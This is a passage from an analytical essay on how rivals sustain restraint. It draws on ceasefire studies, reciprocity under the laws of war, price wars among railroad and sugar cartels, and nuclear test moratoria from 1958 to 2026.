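The score may also measure how much the parties had left unresolved. Two sides plan further talks because they still disagree, and that disagreement could lead them both to include the clause and to violate the agreement later. This may also be why preliminary ceasefires end sooner than definitive ones in Clayton and Sticher's study. Park controlled for whether the agreement came after the war had ended, and agreements that did had a more than 60% lower risk of violation. She still warned against reading the association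 between flexibility and violation as causal. The association therefore does not establish that removing an amendment clause from a draft would make violation less likely.

Her results are closer to the problem of unclear triggers than any laboratory findings, but they don't measure it. An agreement that defines every violation precisely can still schedule talks on a new constitution, and one that is binding and impossible to amend can still contain no rule about eel nets. Testing the effect of unclear triggers would require scoring how precisely each agreement defines the forbidden acts and the permitted responses.

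Park concluded that the effect of third-party enforcement disappears once flexibility is included, but her results are still compatible with a large benefit. Before she included flexibility, a clause providing for third-party enforcement was associated with a 78% lower risk of violation. Afterward, the estimated reduction was still about 70%, though it was no longer statistically significant. With only 50 agreements, a large benefit can be hard to distinguish from chance.

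In Park's data, joint committees looked worse, as signatories violated 90% of the agreements that provided for one, half of them within 11 days of taking effect. But Fortna found that joint commissions lengthened peace between states. Park measured the time until the first confirmed clash, while Fortna studied whether war resumed. A committee that has barely met can't prevent a clash in the first two weeks, but it may be mainly useful for stopping that clash from leading to others. Park also couldn't tell from her data whether the promised committees had been formed by the time of the first clash.

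Several other results suggest that a ceasefire can survive a first clash. The Colombian peace talks survived four deadly incidents. *Understanding Ceasefires* describes Wiehler's study of two ceasefires in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, where mistaken or excessive retaliation could turn a violation into wider fighting. She argues that a party should retaliate enough to discourage exploitation, but not so much that it destroys an agreement it wants to keep. This resembles Axelrod's advice to return slightly less harm than one received.

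The gap between signing an agreement and the start of the ceasefire creates a separate danger. In 24 of Park's 50 agreements, the ceasefire did not begin on the day of signing. Among the agreements that the parties eventually violated, 31% saw fighting in this interval. The fighting may not have breached the agreement, but each side had a last chance to improve its position before the lines froze. A known start date can create an incentive similar to the incentive to defect in the last round of a game with a known end.

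Parties might do better to schedule the restraint itself in steps. Yamada cites a 2023 study of local ceasefires in Syria by Lundgren, Svensson and Karakus, which found that violence was more likely to decline when the agreement set out its implementation step by step. This fits Schelling's advice to divide what is at stake. Each side knows what it must do next, which it would not know under an open-ended plan to talk later.

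### Armed groups outside the agreement

Of Park's 50 agreements, 64% left out at least one armed group. If such groups commonly provoke the signatories into fighting, these agreements should have failed sooner than the rest. Park estimated that they lasted slightly longer, but the difference was not significant. Excluded groups may matter less than Stedman feared. Alternatively, parties may sign without a dangerous rival only when they are confident they can cope with it, and otherwise wait for it to sign.

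Clayton and Sticher's evidence is more favourable to the spoiler explanation. Each additional pair of enemies in a conflict, usually the government and a rebel group, was associated with about a 44% higher risk that a ceasefire would end, so a government fighting three groups would face about twice the risk of one fighting a single group. The association was weaker and no longer significant when they compared only preliminary and definitive ceasefires. Park likewise found that each additional signatory raised the risk of violation by about 8%, but only when she measured time from the day the agreement took effect.

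A count of armed groups measures spoiling only indirectly. Wars with many groups may be harder to pause even if none of them attacks to wreck a truce, because a government can use troops freed on one front to fight on another. Kydd and Walter's model predicts, more specifically, that an attack does the most damage when the other side believes the leaders could have prevented it. To test this, researchers would need to know who carried out each attack and what the other side believed about the leaders' control, which these datasets don't record.

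*Muddying the Waters* extends the argument by attributing ceasefire failure partly to the wider opposition to the government, including organisations outside the civil war that may have no interest in the ceasefire. If mass protests weaken a government during a truce, the rebels may decide they could now win more by fighting, even if no protester wants the truce to fail.

Much of the violence that remains after a ceasefire comes from parties that never agreed to stop. Yamada compared the number of violent events in the twelve months before and after ceasefires began. Yamada found limited evidence of a general decline in violence, but battles between governments and rebels fell more sharply than fighting between non-state groups. Yamada also cites a 2020 study in which Bara found that new groups, or groups outside the process that ended the war, committed much of the violence after civil wars.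 A local observer could therefore think a ceasefire had failed even though both signatories were largely keeping it.

Before-and-after comparisons can overstate a ceasefire's effect. According to *Costs and Cover*, parties are more likely to agree to a ceasefire when violence is intense. A calmer month tends to follow an unusually bloody one even without an agreement, so part of any fall in violence after a ceasefire would probably have happened anyway. This makes the limited evidence of an overall decline in Yamada's data more discouraging. The difference between kinds of violence is harder to explain this way, though battle violence may have risen the most beforehand.

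*Costs and Cover* also found that ceasefires are more likely when leaders have political cover, for example during mediation. A leader who can tell supporters he is responding to a mediator may accept a truce he would otherwise have called a surrender. But if he agreed mainly because the mediator was there, he might abandon the truce when the mediator leaves. Clayton and Sticher found no sign of this in a related test. Agreements signed by the UN or a major power did not end significantly sooner than others.

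### Reputation from one truce to the next

A government fighting several rebel groups has a reason to keep its word to each of them. Bara and Clayton (2023), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, tested whether rebel groups learn from how a state treats other groups. They found that after a state entered and honoured a ceasefire with one group, others were more likely to make ceasefires with it or to reduce their military activity.

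In the laboratory, players were more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous partner had cooperated. The rebels in Bara and Clayton's account respond instead to how the state treated other groups, which game theorists call indirect reciprocity. This gives a state more to lose by cheating, since a violation against one group can lead the others to abandon their restraint. On the lake, Norby might honour its bargain with Sundby partly because a third village is deciding whether to trust Norby.

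The ceasefires could also come close together for reasons other than reputation, even if no group paid attention to the others. A new president who wants peace may approach every group at once, or a failed harvest may leave them all short of food. It would help to know whether rebels respond less when they had no way of learning how the state behaved, or when a different leader had made the earlier truce.

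An earlier ceasefire does not always make the next one more durable. When Clayton and Sticher controlled for previous ceasefires, those that followed a bare cessation of hostilities had about 1.6 times the risk of ending. Earlier preliminary or definitive ceasefires made no significant difference. Repeated bare cessations may be a sign that a war is hard to stop, or the parties may have learned from earlier failures to expect another. Sticher's tables record only whether there was an earlier ceasefire and what kind it was, whereas Bara and Clayton's argument depends on whether the state honoured it.

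## Statistical studies of rivals, the laws of war and cartels

Most data on ceasefires record how long restraint lasted. To learn whether parties copy each other's restraint, researchers need a record of what each side did to the other. Political scientists have built such records for rival states and armies at war, and economists have for cartels.

### Scoring friendly and hostile acts

To produce event data, a person or a program records from news reports who did what to whom and when, and scores each act. On a widely used scale by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, a military attack scores −10 and military aid +8.3. Researchers add up the scores for each week or month, then test whether one government's conduct depends on how the other recently treated it, after accounting for its own usual behavior.

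Suppose Norby's score each month is 0.6 times its own score last month plus 0.2 times Sundby's, and Sundby behaves the same way. If Sundby makes a friendly gesture worth 5, Norby's score rises by 1 the next month and by 1.2 the month after. The effect then fades and is almost gone within a year. A council that gave up after a month would miss most of the response.

Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street*, studied four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Game theorists and psychologists had recommended opening with cooperative gestures and then reciprocating, but critics doubted that governments behaved this way. Goldstein and Freeman found that the three powers' conduct was a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. The three relationships also affected one another unevenly, so studying only the two superpowers would have missed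 part of the pattern.

Instead of reciprocating, some parties press harder when the other side yields and ease off when it resists, which Goldstein and Pevehouse call bullying in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*. To distinguish bullying from reciprocity, they built weekly series of conflict and cooperation in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995. The distinction matters for Osgood's advice to begin with a small concession, because a bully would respond by pressing harder.

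Separate weekly counts of civilians killed or hurt in Bosnia suggest that reciprocity can be one-sided. Bosniac forces attacked civilians more when Serb atrocities were increasing. Serb forces did not attack civilians in response to Bosniac attacks, but they attacked civilians less after conquering territory. Bosniac restraint would therefore probably have done little to protect Bosniac civilians.

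Event data contain only what reporters found out, so they are better for studying public quarrels than secret violations. Adding scores together can also hide a violation, as when a trade deal offsets a border clash in the same month. Two rivals may also appear to be responding to each other when both are responding to a third party. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* addresses this problem by examining whether reciprocity, great-power influence or both encouraged cooperation within 12 pairs of states.

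### How closely enemies match each other

In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) examined wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, he scored each side's conduct toward the other on issues such as prisoners, civilians, chemical weapons and ceasefires, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. He sorted the cases into four levels of compliance, from full (no reported violations) to none (frequent major violations).

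The table, calculated from Morrow's counts, shows how a side behaved at each level of its enemy's compliance. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Enemy's compliance | Own compliance full | High | Low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 69% | 27% | 4% | 1% |
| High | 25% | 52% | 18% | 5% |
| Low | 7% | 39% | 41% | 12% |
| None | 3% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

The two sides were at the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases, or 54%. If their conduct had been unrelated, about 33% would have matched. They were within one level of each other in 93% of cases, though about 78% would have been that close by chance.

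The bottom row fits tit-for-tat badly. When the enemy ignored the rules, the other side did the same only a fifth of the time, and in 40% of cases its compliance was high or full. Some of these parties could not retaliate. Ethiopia, for example, had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing. In seven cases, though, a side kept treating enemy wounded humanely despite the enemy's conduct.

Two sides can also behave alike without retaliation. Both armies in an unusually bitter war may behave badly, and nearly everyone may obey a rule that is easy to obey. Morrow therefore controlled for the subject of the rule, the intensity of the war and other factors, and still found that each side's compliance depended on the other's.

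The technical companion to that chapter (Morrow 2009, in *Modeling Minutia*) uses a model to show how expectations alone can produce matching. Soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs, and each honours or violates a rule. Each gets 0 if both honour it and −1 if both violate it. If only one honours it, that soldier gets *V*, and the violator gets *T* minus a personal cost of committing an atrocity, which varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the army. When *V* is below −1, honouring the rule alone is the worst outcome.

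With *T* at 0.1 and *V* at −1.3, the same two armies can settle into any of three patterns, in which about 16%, about 64% or all of the soldiers violate the rule. In the worse two patterns, many soldiers who would rather comply commit violations because they expect the enemy to. Nobody in this model retaliates, since no soldier is punished for what he did earlier. Two armies could therefore behave alike throughout a war without either enforcing the rule.

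The timing of violations is better evidence that one side is responding to the other. Morrow estimates that a side's daily risk of committing its first violation falls by more than half within the first month of a war, but jumps once the enemy has committed one. He puts the chance of a violation in return at over 40% the next day and almost five in six within five days.

He also estimated a 95% chance that the other side would commit a violation within a month, which is hard to reconcile with his own counts. At least one side committed violations in 398 pairings of enemies and subjects, and in 121 of these the other side never did. The estimate may mainly describe the cases he could date. Even in those cases, a side that committed a violation soon after its enemy did may have planned it anyway.

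### Treaties and unclear rules

Morrow found that when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, they responded 28% to 162% more strongly to each other's conduct, depending on the comparison. They were also somewhat more likely to comply fully. His earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), found that democracies complied better after ratifying, while ratification did not affect the conduct of other states.

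A ratified treaty on the law of war often works as a conditional pledge. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) traces how this law developed from rules that bound a state only towards enemies who had also accepted them, and that the state could suspend after a breach. Joint ratification could therefore strengthen reciprocity by establishing that both sides had made the pledge. Any link between joint ratification and compliance could also be a selection effect, if states mostly ratify rules they expect to keep.

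A simple comparison of wars with and without treaties can mislead. Morrow grouped the rules that individual soldiers have the least opportunity to break, which cover chemical and biological weapons, ceasefires, bombing and conduct at sea. Both sides fully complied in 57% of these cases when both had ratified, and in 37% when neither had. But no state has ratified a treaty on aerial bombing, so all 80 bombing cases count as ones where neither side had ratified. Without them, both sides fully complied in 24 of the remaining 39 such cases, or 62%. The estimates that control for the subject of the rule are better evidence that ratification matters.

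Morrow also scored how clearly each violation broke the law, which comes closer to a test of unclear triggers than anything in the ceasefire studies. When at least one side had not ratified the treaty, clear violations drew stronger responses than disputed ones. When both had ratified, clarity made no difference, but only ten of those cases involved violations whose legality was in dispute, too few to show that unclear rules are harmless.

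Morrow found no general tendency for a side to answer violations of one rule by violating another, which is encouraging for agreements that cover several activities. For example, armies that bombed cities in return for bombing did not generally start killing prisoners as well. He considered this evidence weak because his method could miss individual cases of such retaliation and some regular ones.

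### Who controls the act

Morrow expected compliance to be worse where individuals had more opportunity to violate a rule, because their acts make it harder to tell what the enemy's government intends. A soldier cannot use poison gas unless his commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a man who is trying to surrender. The data fit this prediction. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons, followed by ceasefires. It was worst on the treatment of civilians and second worst on the treatment of prisoners.

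| Subject of the rule | Cases | Violations by at least one side | Violations by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 |
| Ceasefires and flags of truce | 34 | 21 | 15 |
| Prisoners | 85 | 79 | 62 |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 |

The gap in this ranking comes partly from how Morrow scored missing information. He assumed that an army had committed a few violations against prisoners or civilians if he had no information about how it treated them, since even disciplined armies commit some. He assumed that gas had not been used if nobody had reported it, because other researchers had investigated such reports thoroughly. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the ranking stayed the same when he dropped the assumed scores for prisoners and civilians.

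Reciprocity may also be stronger where commanders control the act, but this is less certain. Across all cases, the two sides' levels of compliance were closer on the rules that left soldiers little opportunity to act alone. Most of this closeness came from wars in which both sides fully complied. When Morrow counted only cases with at least one violation, the difference reversed, and when he counted only cases in which both sides had committed violations, it disappeared. With gas, for example, only one side committed violations in 14 of the 23 cases that had any. Central control seems to help mainly by preventing the first violation. Once a violation occurs, retaliation may depend more on the other side's ability to carry it out.

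Enemies responded to violations that a government had not ordered at least as strongly as to those that were official policy, even though the official ones were usually worse. Morrow suggests that retaliation may be more useful against unauthorised acts, because it can persuade a government to discipline its troops, whereas a government that has chosen to commit violations has already taken retaliation into account. If so, Norby might reasonably retaliate for a net set by a Sundby deckhand, provided that Sundby's council could have stopped him.

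Morrow's scores summarise a whole war, so they cannot show a sequence of violation, retaliation and return to restraint. Armies also hide atrocities and invent accusations, so he preferred the work of historians writing decades later. The belligerents had much poorer information when they decided how to respond.

### Price wars on the railroads

The Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads, carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated openly, before federal law banned such agreements, and the trade press published its rates and tonnage every week. Economists therefore had 328 weeks of data, from January 1880 to April 1886, to test Green and Porter's theory that a cartel needs occasional price wars even when nobody cheats.

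In a 1983 study, Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone could explain the railroads' prices, without the cartel switching between cooperation and price wars. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, his estimates amount to 246 weeks of cooperation. Trade press reports imply 203 weeks, and price records in an 1893 Senate report imply 251. For 1885 alone, the press reports give 12 weeks and Porter's estimates give 26. Researchers disagree about when the arrangement was in force, even though the cartel operated openly and weekly prices are available.

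Porter's result was consistent with the theory, but ordinary cheating would also produce switches. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) therefore looked at what came before the price wars. If railroads were responding to signs of cheating, wars should have followed weeks in which one railroad carried an unusually large share of the traffic. He found little evidence of this, but some evidence that unexpected changes in demand set off the wars.

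Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion with better data on demand. They used spot and futures prices for grain to separate the changes in demand that traders had expected from those that surprised them. The surprises set off price wars, while the cartel handled expected changes, such as the yearly reopening of the Great Lakes to rival steamships, by adjusting its prices. On the lake, a cold spring that everyone had forecast would therefore do less damage to the bargain than an unexpected one.

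Entry and debt may also have contributed. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, linked cuts in the official rate to the entry of new railroads as well as unexpected changes in demand. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) points to debt. The railroads had borrowed heavily and their cartel often broke down, while a cartel of express delivery companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. A firm that needs cash to pay its lenders may behave as if it had a low discount factor. But this compares only two cartels, and the express companies may have differed from the railroads in other ways that mattered.

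### How long cartels last

In one sample of modern international cartels, the average cartel lasted just under six years, though some cartels last decades. Cheating and poor monitoring end some cartels, but new competitors and changing economic conditions cause more trouble. Whenever circumstances change, members face Fearon's bargaining problem again, and price wars often begin as disputes over how to revise the agreement.

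A cartel's internal records sometimes show what its members were thinking. Levenstein used such records from the bromine industry between 1885 and 1914 in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* She found that whether firms managed to collude depended partly on the factors in the repeated-game models, including the discount rate, what firms could observe, and how they designed rewards and punishments.

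In a 2011 article, Levenstein and Valerie Suslow estimated what makes international cartels end, separating those broken up by the authorities from those that collapsed on their own. Cartels with a compensation scheme, which sets out in advance how members will make up for shifts in demand, were less likely to break up. Those that punished suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. This suggests that frequent punishment is a bad sign, whereas in Green and Porter's model it is part of normal operation. Punishment itself may not do harm, however, because cartels whose members never cheat have no reason to punish anyone.

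These figures come mostly from cartels that prosecutors caught, so they leave out those that nobody discovered. Suppose half of all cartels last two years and half last ten, and each year of operation has a 10% chance of leaving evidence that later reaches a prosecutor. Prosecutors will learn of 19% of the short cartels and 65% of the long ones. The known cartels will have lasted 8.2 years on average, compared with six for all cartels. The bias could run the other way if the most durable cartels last because they leave no evidence. When the authorities break up a cartel that was working well, its age at that point is a poor guide to how long its members would have kept to the bargain.

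### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners formed the Sugar Institute in the late 1920s, and detailed notes of its weekly meetings survive. Genesove and Mullin used them in a 2001 study of how firms collude. The institute's rules standardised how refiners did business, so that secret discounts would be easier to notice. A refiner could no longer pass off special terms for one customer as an ordinary difference in how it sold sugar. The institute did not fix prices or output.

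The refiners could not foresee every case when they wrote the rules, and they spent much of their time in meetings interpreting and revising them. A firm could explain an unusual sale before its rivals mistook it for cheating, and the group could investigate whether an accused firm had broken a rule. Two village councils that met every week could have dealt with the schoolteacher's eel net in the same way, even if they had not anticipated it when they made their bargain.

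Refiners did cheat, but their rivals usually retaliated in a limited way instead of starting a general price war, partly because of their contracts with the agents who sold their sugar. This is closer to the mild retaliation Axelrod favoured than to the rare and severe punishments that theorists derived for cartels. The refiners could keep retaliation mild because they could use their meetings to find out what had happened.

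The notes describe a single industry, and no comparable group of refiners went without meetings, so Genesove and Mullin could not measure how much the meetings prolonged the arrangement. The members also knew they were keeping records and may have left out their worst conduct. Few competitors could now copy the method openly, because antitrust law restricts such meetings, including any that AI companies might hold to agree on a slowdown.

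## Nuclear test moratoria from 1958 to 2026

On three occasions, nuclear powers have stopped testing without a treaty in force that required it. Several of the governments were the same each time, but the results were very different.

| Pause | Who stopped | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1961 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later |
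| 1985–1987 | The Soviet Union alone | The Soviet Union resumed on 26 February 1987 |
| Since the early 1990s | Russia, Britain and the United States, joined for good by France and China in 1996 | No member has openly resumed |

### A one-year offer

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The fallout alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States went ahead with a series it had planned for that spring and summer, but also agreed to a conference of scientists in Geneva on whether a test ban could work.

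In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued the day after the scientists' encouraging report, Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He was willing to renew the pause each year if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress.

All three countries hurried to test in September and October, before negotiations were due to open on 31 October, just as some ceasefire signatories keep fighting between signing and the start date. The United States stopped on schedule, but the Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November. In a foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), the weapons scientist John Foster notes that Premier Nikita Khrushchev had accepted the date for talks but not the moratorium.

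These tests met Eisenhower's condition for resuming US testing. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that they had released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its pause "for the time being". The Soviet Union held no more tests that year. Eisenhower's decision to wait may not have caused this, since the Soviet series may already have been over. But if the Soviet tests had automatically restarted US testing, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

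The United States later extended its pause to the end of 1959. In August of that year, the Soviet government promised not to test unless "the Western Powers" resumed, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. On 29 December, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States would be free to resume testing when its pause expired two days later. He promised only to give notice before any test.

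From January 1960, the American pause had no end date or stated condition. The Soviet pledge had a condition, but an unclear one. On 13 February, France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian Sahara, and it held three more tests by the end of April 1961. The Soviet statement did not settle whether a French test released Moscow from its promise, because France was a Western power but had no earlier tests to "resume".

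### What the two sides could detect

The Geneva scientists had proposed a network of 170 control posts. They expected it to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. The negotiators never settled these questions, and nobody built the network. During the moratorium each side relied on its own intelligence.

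The estimate for underground tests depended largely on a single American explosion. Further American tests in October 1958 seemed to show that the scientists had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. This new information set the talks back, although according to Burr and Montford it later proved wrong.

American officials also worried about decoupling, in which a tester muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Gray's *Memorandum of Meeting* (1959) records a discussion of this among Eisenhower's senior advisers in December 1959. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, thought existing methods could identify explosions above a few kilotons, but decoupling could hide much larger ones. A suitable cavity would cost $20 million to $50 million, and he asked whether the Soviets would go to that trouble. Secretary of State Christian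 Herter suggested that uncertainty might deter them better than a known limit, because they could not be sure which tests would escape notice.

When the attorney general asked whether the Soviets had tested underground, CIA director Allen Dulles replied that there was no evidence at all. Decades later, Foster also wrote that neither country tested between November 1958 and September 1961. Doubts about monitoring helped prevent a treaty, but undetected cheating did not end the moratorium.

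The advisers also disagreed about what counted as a test. The Defense Department wanted to check that warheads would not explode by accident, and these checks could release a little nuclear energy. Herter was willing to call them experiments, but John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that the press would call them weapons tests and give the Soviets a propaganda victory. From 1960 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran a series of them, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. Governments were still arguing in 2026 about which experiments count as tests.

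### Why the Soviet Union resumed

Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and began two days later. Foster counted 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. Russia's later official list has 59 tests for all of 1961, so the Americans probably missed some or counted several together. The accepted yield of the largest bomb is about 50 megatons, though Foster put it at 63.

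Many Americans concluded that the Soviets had used the pause as cover for secret preparations. The Soviets had certainly prepared, and a week after the announcement, American intelligence analysts estimated in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) that work at the test sites had been under way for many months. But the United States had planned for resumption too. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy described ordering preparations for a small series as early as February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year. Preparation explains how the Soviet Union could test so many weapons so quickly, but it does not show that Moscow always meant to break the pause, because a government that only feared an American resumption would also have prepared.

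The Berlin crisis better explains the timing. The day after the announcement, the CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) attributed the decision to Khrushchev's concern that he was losing his chance of Western concessions on Berlin, especially after East Germany closed the border there. The White House (1961) called Berlin a pretext, since Moscow had created the crisis itself.

But the border closure came too late to have caused the decision. East Germany closed the border on 13 August, while AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes a Kremlin meeting in July at which Khrushchev told his scientists that testing would resume. The wider crisis could still have influenced him, because it had begun in June, when he renewed his demands over Berlin.

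The intelligence estimate of 7 September attributed the Soviet resumption of testing to both political and military motives. Soviet designers had growing reasons to test, most urgently for missile defences, and the generals were pressing for it. In the spring, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame. By July or August it had not done so, and the Berlin dispute made a show of strength more attractive.

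The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Khrushchev at the July meeting that the tests would yield little technically and would harm international security. He was the only one there to object openly.

The French tests explain less of the Soviet decision to resume testing. In May 1961, the Soviet Union threatened to resume if France continued, but France held no tests between then and the Soviet announcement, as an American negotiator pointed out in Geneva that September. If French testing had been the main reason, that gap should have made resumption less likely. The French programme did give Moscow an argument, because any results France shared with its allies would have helped NATO. The most plausible account is that testing had become more valuable to the Soviet military and that the Berlin crisis then determined when the tests would resume.

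### The American reply

The White House learned of the announcement through intelligence channels shortly before Moscow broadcast it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. President Kennedy offered to ban all tests that produced fallout and left the offer open until 9 September. On 5 September, while the offer was still open, he ordered the United States to resume testing in the laboratory and underground, without fallout (Kennedy 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). Khrushchev rejected the offer on its last day, and the first American explosion followed on 15 September.

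The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost six months after the Soviet series ended. It had dismantled much of its equipment in Nevada and the Pacific during the pause, and Foster described the return to testing as slow, painful and very expensive. But the intelligence analysts thought it very unlikely that new designs from the Soviet tests could change the military balance within a few months, so the United States still had time to catch up after letting its readiness lapse.

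The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. When they returned to negotiating a full ban, they could not agree on inspections. The United States first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, but by early 1963 Kennedy would consider as few as five. Khrushchev was willing to allow two or three. He explained in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict, in which inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying.

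The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory. Testing continued underground for almost three decades.

### Gorbachev's unmatched pause

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests until the end of the year. He offered to continue if the United States joined him. It didn't, but he extended the pause to the end of March 1986, and then until the next American test. The United States tested in April. The Soviet government announced that it was no longer bound, but the Chernobyl nuclear accident followed two weeks later, and in May Gorbachev renewed the pause until August, when he extended it to the end of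 the year. By the time the Soviet Union tested again, on 26 February 1987, the United States had held more than 20 tests during the pause.

Gorbachev's pause resembled the kind of opening concession that Osgood had recommended. But the Reagan administration maintained that the United States had to test nuclear weapons as long as it relied on them to deter attack. It wanted to keep old designs reliable and develop new ones. It also pointed out that the Soviet Union had completed a busy series of tests just before stopping, so a pause at that moment would disadvantage Moscow less than Washington.

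Trust was also low. A 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons was still unratified amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to the historian Michael Krepon's *The return of nuclear testing?* in Arms Control Wonk. The memory of 1961 added to the distrust. In September 1985, a month into Gorbachev's pause, Foster cited the Soviet record as proof that Moscow could prepare a large test series in secret, and repeated Kennedy's warning about being fooled twice.

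Better monitoring might have answered the second objection but not the first. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, but the administration didn't change its policy. It seems to have preferred both sides testing to neither side testing, a situation game theorists call deadlock. If Norby earned more when both villages fished than when both rested, Sundby could not get it to rest by offering to rest too or by threatening to fish.

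The repeated extensions also made the Soviet condition less believable, since Moscow kept its pause through one American test after another. But Gorbachev had some success with other audiences. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union kept its pause, though the provision did not become law. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which cleared the way for both to ratify the 1974 treaty two years later.

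### Linked pauses, 1991 to 1996

The third pause began at different times in different countries. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990. Protesters in Kazakhstan had made the main Soviet test site increasingly hard to use, and the Kazakh leadership closed it in August 1991. That October, Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium, which Russia inherited and extended. France suspended its tests in April 1992. In the United States, Congress passed a law that stopped testing for nine months from October 1992, allowed at most 15 more tests after that, and banned all tests from October 1996 unless another country tested. Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop too.

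In July 1993, President Clinton extended the American pause in testing for as long as no other country tested. If one did, he would order preparations for new tests and ask Congress to approve them. China tested on 5 October. Clinton ordered the preparations but went no further, and in March 1994 he extended the pause again.

China held six more tests by the end of July 1996. President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would also test again, and France exploded six devices in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. Some histories overlook this series. Hall's *30 years later* (2026) dates the French pause from 1992, but also describes how the Chinese and French plans for final tests strained the treaty talks.

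The pause survived partly because Clinton's policy, if another country tested, was to prepare for tests before resuming them. Like Eisenhower in 1958, he had also left himself free to ignore a test that met his condition. The Chinese and French tests threatened the other nuclear powers less because both governments presented them as the last they needed before a treaty. China also conducted only 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, whereas the United States had conducted more than 1,000, so a few more could not give China a decisive lead.

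A third country's test seems to matter mainly when one of the main rivals is looking for a reason to resume testing. France tested during the first and third moratoria, but only the first collapsed. In 1961, the Soviet military wanted to resume regardless of the French tests. In 1995, the US and Russian governments mostly did not want to resume, and both had something to lose if they did. The UN General Assembly had unanimously called for treaty negotiations in 1993, and nearly all states without nuclear weapons wanted them to succeed. In May 1995, these states agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely after the nuclear powers promised a test ban by the end of 1996.

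Friendly relations cannot be the only thing sustaining the pause, because it has lasted through many years of hostility between Russia and the United States, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The end of the Cold War could still explain much of the pause by itself.

In August 1996, India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the negotiating conference, which worked by consensus. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and China has signed without ratifying. The moratoria that were meant to last until the treaty took effect have therefore continued without it. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but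 none of the five older nuclear powers resumed testing in response.

### Better monitoring and less need to test

The treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, began building a global monitoring system even though the treaty was not in force. By February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified, according to the organisation's head (Floyd, 2026). They detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

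Seismologists can often distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes by their waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which two masses of rock slip past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves. The monitoring system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more anywhere in the world. This is a tenth of the underground yield that the Geneva scientists had hoped to detect in 1958. The system detected all six North Korean tests. Near old test sites, where seismologists can compare signals with recordings of earlier explosions, the limit may be a few tonnes or less.

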